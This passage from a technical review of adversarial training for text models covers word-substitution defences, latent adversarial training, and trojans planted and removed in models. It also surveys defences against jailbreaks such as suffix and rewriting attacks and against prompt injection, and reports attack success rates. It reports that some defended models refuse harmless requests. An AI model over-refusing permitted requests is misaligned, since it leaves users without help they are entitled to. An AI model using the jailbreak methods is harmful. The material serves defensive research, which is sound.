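| Token-aware VAT | 94.8% | 31.0% | 93.0% | 28.2% |
| FreeLB, larger perturbations | 95.1% | 51.5% | 93.2% | 45.3% |

FreeLB takes several gradient steps on the word vectors to raise the loss on the true label. Token-aware VAT adjusts the perturbation word by word. Both slightly improved clean accuracy, whereas adversarial training on images usually lowers it. But models trained with either method lost about two-thirds of their accuracy under attack.

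The main reason is that word substitutions lie outside the ball of perturbations used in training. For the last row, Li and colleagues removed the limit on the perturbation's length and took 30 steps on AG News and 10 on IMDB. In a separate comparison on AG News, widening FreeLB's radius from 0.01 to 1 raised accuracy under TextFooler from 30.5% to 45.8% and lowered clean accuracy by only half a point. But under BERT-Attack, which uses a language model to suggest replacements, the model with larger perturbations scored lower on AG News than standard FreeLB, 41.8% compared with 43.9%.

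Some defences train on lists of synonyms instead of a ball, and they have the same weakness. DNE, for example, kept 44.9% accuracy on AG News when it trained on the attacker's lists and 28.7% when it trained on different ones. There is no standard list either. Li and colleagues allowed up to 50 replacements per word, while *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP* (2025) uses the eight nearest neighbours within a fixed distance.

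Results for the same method therefore vary a lot between papers. *Fooling the Textual Fooler via Randomizing Latent Representations* (2023) reports 49.9% for FreeLB on AG News under TextFooler, compared with 31.6% in the table. On other tasks, *Subspace Defense* (2024) reports between 11.0% and 27.4%, with clean accuracies of 83% to 91%.

Text models can also mislead an attack's search by means other than their gradients. A defence called SAFER classifies many randomly altered copies of a text. Li and colleagues found that its accuracy under TextFooler was 78.6% when they counted each copy's predicted class as a vote, but 31.8% when they averaged the copies' logits. They explain that nearly all the copies receive the same predicted class, so replacing one word seldom changes the score and the attack gets little indication of progress. The usual check, an attack that uses only the model's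 outputs, would miss this problem because the outputs themselves hide the errors.

### Latent adversarial training

Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, moved the perturbation deeper into the network. Let f be the first part of the network, which turns an input x into activations, and g the rest. Latent adversarial training solves

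$$\min_\theta\ \sum_i\ \max_{\|\delta_i\|_p\le\epsilon} L\big(g(f(x_i)+\delta_i),\,y_i\big)$$

The inner search uses PGD on the activations and keeps them within their range in the current batch. The loss uses the correct output y rather than the model's own prediction, so the method is closer to ordinary adversarial training than to VAT.

Casper and colleagues argue that deeper layers represent inputs in a more compact and abstract form, so a failure that is hard to trigger by searching through inputs may be easier to trigger by perturbing activations. Training could then fix the failure even if nobody has found an input that causes it. The aim is to fix such failures, not to stop attackers who can alter activations. Some of the perturbed activations correspond to no possible input, which Casper and colleagues see as an advantage because a broader search may cover failures that developers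 overlook.

A simple inequality shows when this would work. Suppose an unforeseen input x′ has the same correct output as a training input x, and its activations are within ε of those for x. Then f(x′) − f(x) is one of the perturbations that the search allows, so

$$L\big(g(f(x')),y\big)\ \le\ \max_{\|\delta\|_p\le\epsilon}L\big(g(f(x)+\delta),y\big)$$

A foggy photograph of a dog may be far from the original in pixels but close to it in activations. If so, the right-hand side covers it. But if the early layers amplify the effect of fog, the photograph falls outside the ball in activation space too. The bound also requires the true maximum, which PGD can underestimate.

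Language models keep separate activations for each word, so f(x′) − f(x) isn't defined when x′ has more words than x. Later layers combine information from different words, so training may still help with rewordings, but the inequality doesn't show that it will.

A network could also weaken the training by multiplying its activations by ten in f and dividing them by ten in g, just as a text classifier could by lengthening its word vectors. Scaling the allowed perturbation to the spread of each activation should prevent this, but Casper and colleagues tried it and found no clear difference in the results.

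### What latent training achieved

Casper and colleagues ran experiments on image classification, text classification and text generation. They planted trojans, which are hidden faults that a particular trigger sets off, in each model. They then fine-tuned the models on clean data with latent adversarial training, adversarial training on inputs (word vectors, for text), or random perturbations of the activations. For the two classification tasks, they plotted clean performance against robustness for many versions of each model and measured the area under the curve of best trade-offs.

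For images, they fine-tuned a ResNet-50 for one epoch and tested it on 18 attacks from the expanded ImageNet-UA. Latent training improved the area by 68% more than input-space training did. The advantage was also 68% for trojans triggered by a patch, but only 1.5% for trojans triggered by a natural feature of the picture. These percentages compare two improvements, so they are not percentage points of accuracy.

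Most of the models became more vulnerable to the 18 attacks after input-space training. In Kang and colleagues' tests, L-infinity training had clearly helped against attacks from the same benchmark. Casper and colleagues say the results don't conflict, since some of their own models improved. One epoch of fine-tuning may also be too short to give the benefits of full adversarial training.

The text classifier had to recognise descriptions of people getting hurt. Casper and colleagues perturbed the third of its 24 layers and tested it on examples that people had written to fool such classifiers. Latent training beat perturbing word vectors by 1.1% on these examples and 1.0% on trojans. The researchers chose the layer partly by robust performance and compared layers on the same text-classification test, so that choice could explain part of the gain.

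For text generation, they fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-chat on a mixture of desirable and undesirable text, then on desirable text alone, and measured how unlikely the undesirable text had become. Latent training did better than training on word vectors on one dataset, and the two did not clearly differ on the other. For removing trojans, latent training did better on one dataset and training on word vectors did better on the other, although the trojans were the same. In some settings, every method, including random perturbation, made the trojans more firmly established.

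This experiment measured forgetting in the text generator but did not test it against attacks. Casper and colleagues also found that latent training was less predictable than input-space training, was sensitive to the choice of layer, and was hard to tune because the size of a perturbation has no obvious meaning.

### Training word vectors against jailbreaks

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to provide harmful content it would normally refuse to provide. Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, asked whether training on perturbed word vectors would protect against jailbreaks written in ordinary text. Their main method, continuous adversarial training (CAT), minimises

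$$-\ln p_\theta(y\,|\,x+\delta)+\ln p_\theta(\hat y\,|\,x+\delta)$$

where x is a harmful request, y is a refusal and ŷ is a harmful reply. A ten-step search chooses δ to make the harmful reply more likely. For Mistral-7B, each word vector could move by 5% of the typical length. The method also trains on ordinary conversations to keep the model useful. A pure smoothness penalty would suit this task less well, because if a model already complied with a harmful request, the penalty would make that behaviour more stable.

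The table gives the share of 40 harmful requests on which an attack succeeded, so lower is better. The suffix attack adds text to the request and adjusts that text using gradients. In the rewriting attack, another language model repeatedly revises the request.

| Model | Suffix, before | Suffix, after CAT | Rewriting, before | Rewriting, after CAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 87.5% | 17.5% | 90.0% | 77.5% |
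| Phi-3-Mini | 25% | 5% | 40% | 40% |
| Gemma-2B | 70% | 5% | 27.5% | 15% |

Both attacks change the number of words, so both fall outside the training ball, but the protection carried over much better to suffixes than to rewriting. One possible reason is that the suffix attack and the training search are both designed to raise the probability of a particular harmful reply. A second version of the method, based on preference training, also protected well against rewriting, cutting the success rate of both attacks to 0% on Phi-3-Mini.

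The improvement came mainly from the perturbations. Fine-tuning without them lowered the suffix attack's success rate on Gemma-2B by only 2.5 points, while fine-tuning with perturbations found by a one-step search lowered it by 62.5 points. This result showed no sign of the collapse that one-step training can cause on images, but the experiment covered only one model and one attack.

Xhonneux and colleagues also checked for gradient masking by removing the limit on the perturbation. The attack then succeeded against every model, so the gradients were still of some use. Across models, they found a correlation of 0.99 between the loss under the word-vector attack and the loss under the suffix attack. Their p-value of 0.0075 corresponds to only four models, all versions of Gemma, and the correlation does not cover rewriting attacks.

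CAT also made some models refuse harmless requests. Phi-3-Mini answered 97.5% of simple harmless requests phrased like the harmful ones in training before CAT, and 65% afterward. This resembles excessive invariance in image classifiers, because the model still refuses even though the correct response has changed. The opposite problem also occurred, with models refusing requests phrased like the training data but accepting the same requests when they were phrased more politely.

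### Tests on other attacks

*MixAT* (2025) tested these defences on more models and attacks, and introduced a defence that rewords a request and then perturbs its word vectors, so the ball surrounds the rewording as well as the original. The table shows success rates on 40 harmful requests. "Any attack" counts a request if at least one of seven methods, including simply asking, succeeded. The last column is the share of 250 harmless requests that the model answered. Latent training here is a later version that searches for perturbations that produce particular harmful replies.

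| Model and training | Persuasive rewording | Rewriting by another model | Suffix | Any attack | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B, no defence | 87.5% | 97.5% | 85.0% | 100% | 98.8% |
| CAT | 40.0% | 42.5% | 5.0% | 70.0% | 50.8% |
| Rewordings only | 2.5% | 15.0% | 55.0% | 77.5% | 94.0% |
| MixAT | 0% | 0% | 12.5% | 15.0% | 74.0% |
| Llama3-8B, no defence | 45.0% | 67.5% | 47.5% | 90.0% | 98.0% |
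| CAT | 30.0% | 70.0% | 7.5% | 82.5% | 48.4% |
| Latent, released model | 22.5% | 20.0% | 0% | 40.0% | 63.6% |
| Latent, retrained | 30.0% | 37.5% | 17.5% | 67.5% | 84.4% |
| MixAT | 0% | 2.5% | 22.5% | 25.0% | 40.0% |

CAT again worked well against suffixes, but on Llama3-8B it gave no protection against rewording. Training only on rewordings left Zephyr-7B open to suffixes. Each method thus missed changes that the other covered, as with L-infinity changes and rotations on images. Gradient masking is a less likely explanation for CAT's failures, because attacks built against other Zephyr models did worse against CAT than attacks aimed at it directly.

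MixAT trains on persuasive rewordings, so only the other two attack columns test it against new attacks. The low success rates of those attacks suggest that combining the two kinds of change helps. When the two were used separately in training, at least one attack succeeded on 22.5% of harmful requests for Zephyr-7B and 37.5% for Llama3-8B, compared with 15% and 25% when they were combined. But Llama3-8B trained with MixAT answered fewer than half of the harmless requests, so some of its robustness may come from refusing too much.

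Individual figures in the table are unreliable. Three runs of the rewriting attack against the same CAT model had success rates of 42.5%, 17.5% and 5%. The large difference between CAT and MixAT is probably real, though, because in a test on 240 requests, without the suffix attack, at least one attack succeeded on 56.2% of requests against CAT and 6.7% against MixAT.

The choice of requests can matter as much as the choice of attack. Rewriting attacks succeeded against a Zephyr model trained on suffixes for 7.5% of the usual requests but for 87.5% of harmful requests from another dataset. A model's robustness to an attack on one set of requests may therefore not extend to others.

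Researchers are also trying to explain why perturbing word vectors helps. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) analyses a simplified model with linear attention, in which an attacker changes the last few examples in a prompt. This represents a suffix attack, so the theory covers the kind of attack on which CAT already does best. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) cites a related result, in which training with actual suffixes also protected against much longer ones.

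Perturbation training is also spreading to other uses. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) makes latent training more efficient for classifiers but leaves open-ended generation for later work. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) tests whether robustness in models that rank or score text transfers to attacks not used in training.

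Perturbing word vectors doesn't always improve on ordinary text training. *SecPO* (2026) studied prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a model processes. It first trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to prefer safe responses, using a fixed set of injected texts, and attacks succeeded 1.8% of the time. It then tried six ways of perturbing the word vectors, and attacks succeeded between 2.2% and 7.0% of the time, although the baseline had left little room for improvement. The paper used text attacks for the rest of its experiments, partly because real attackers supply text, not word vectors.
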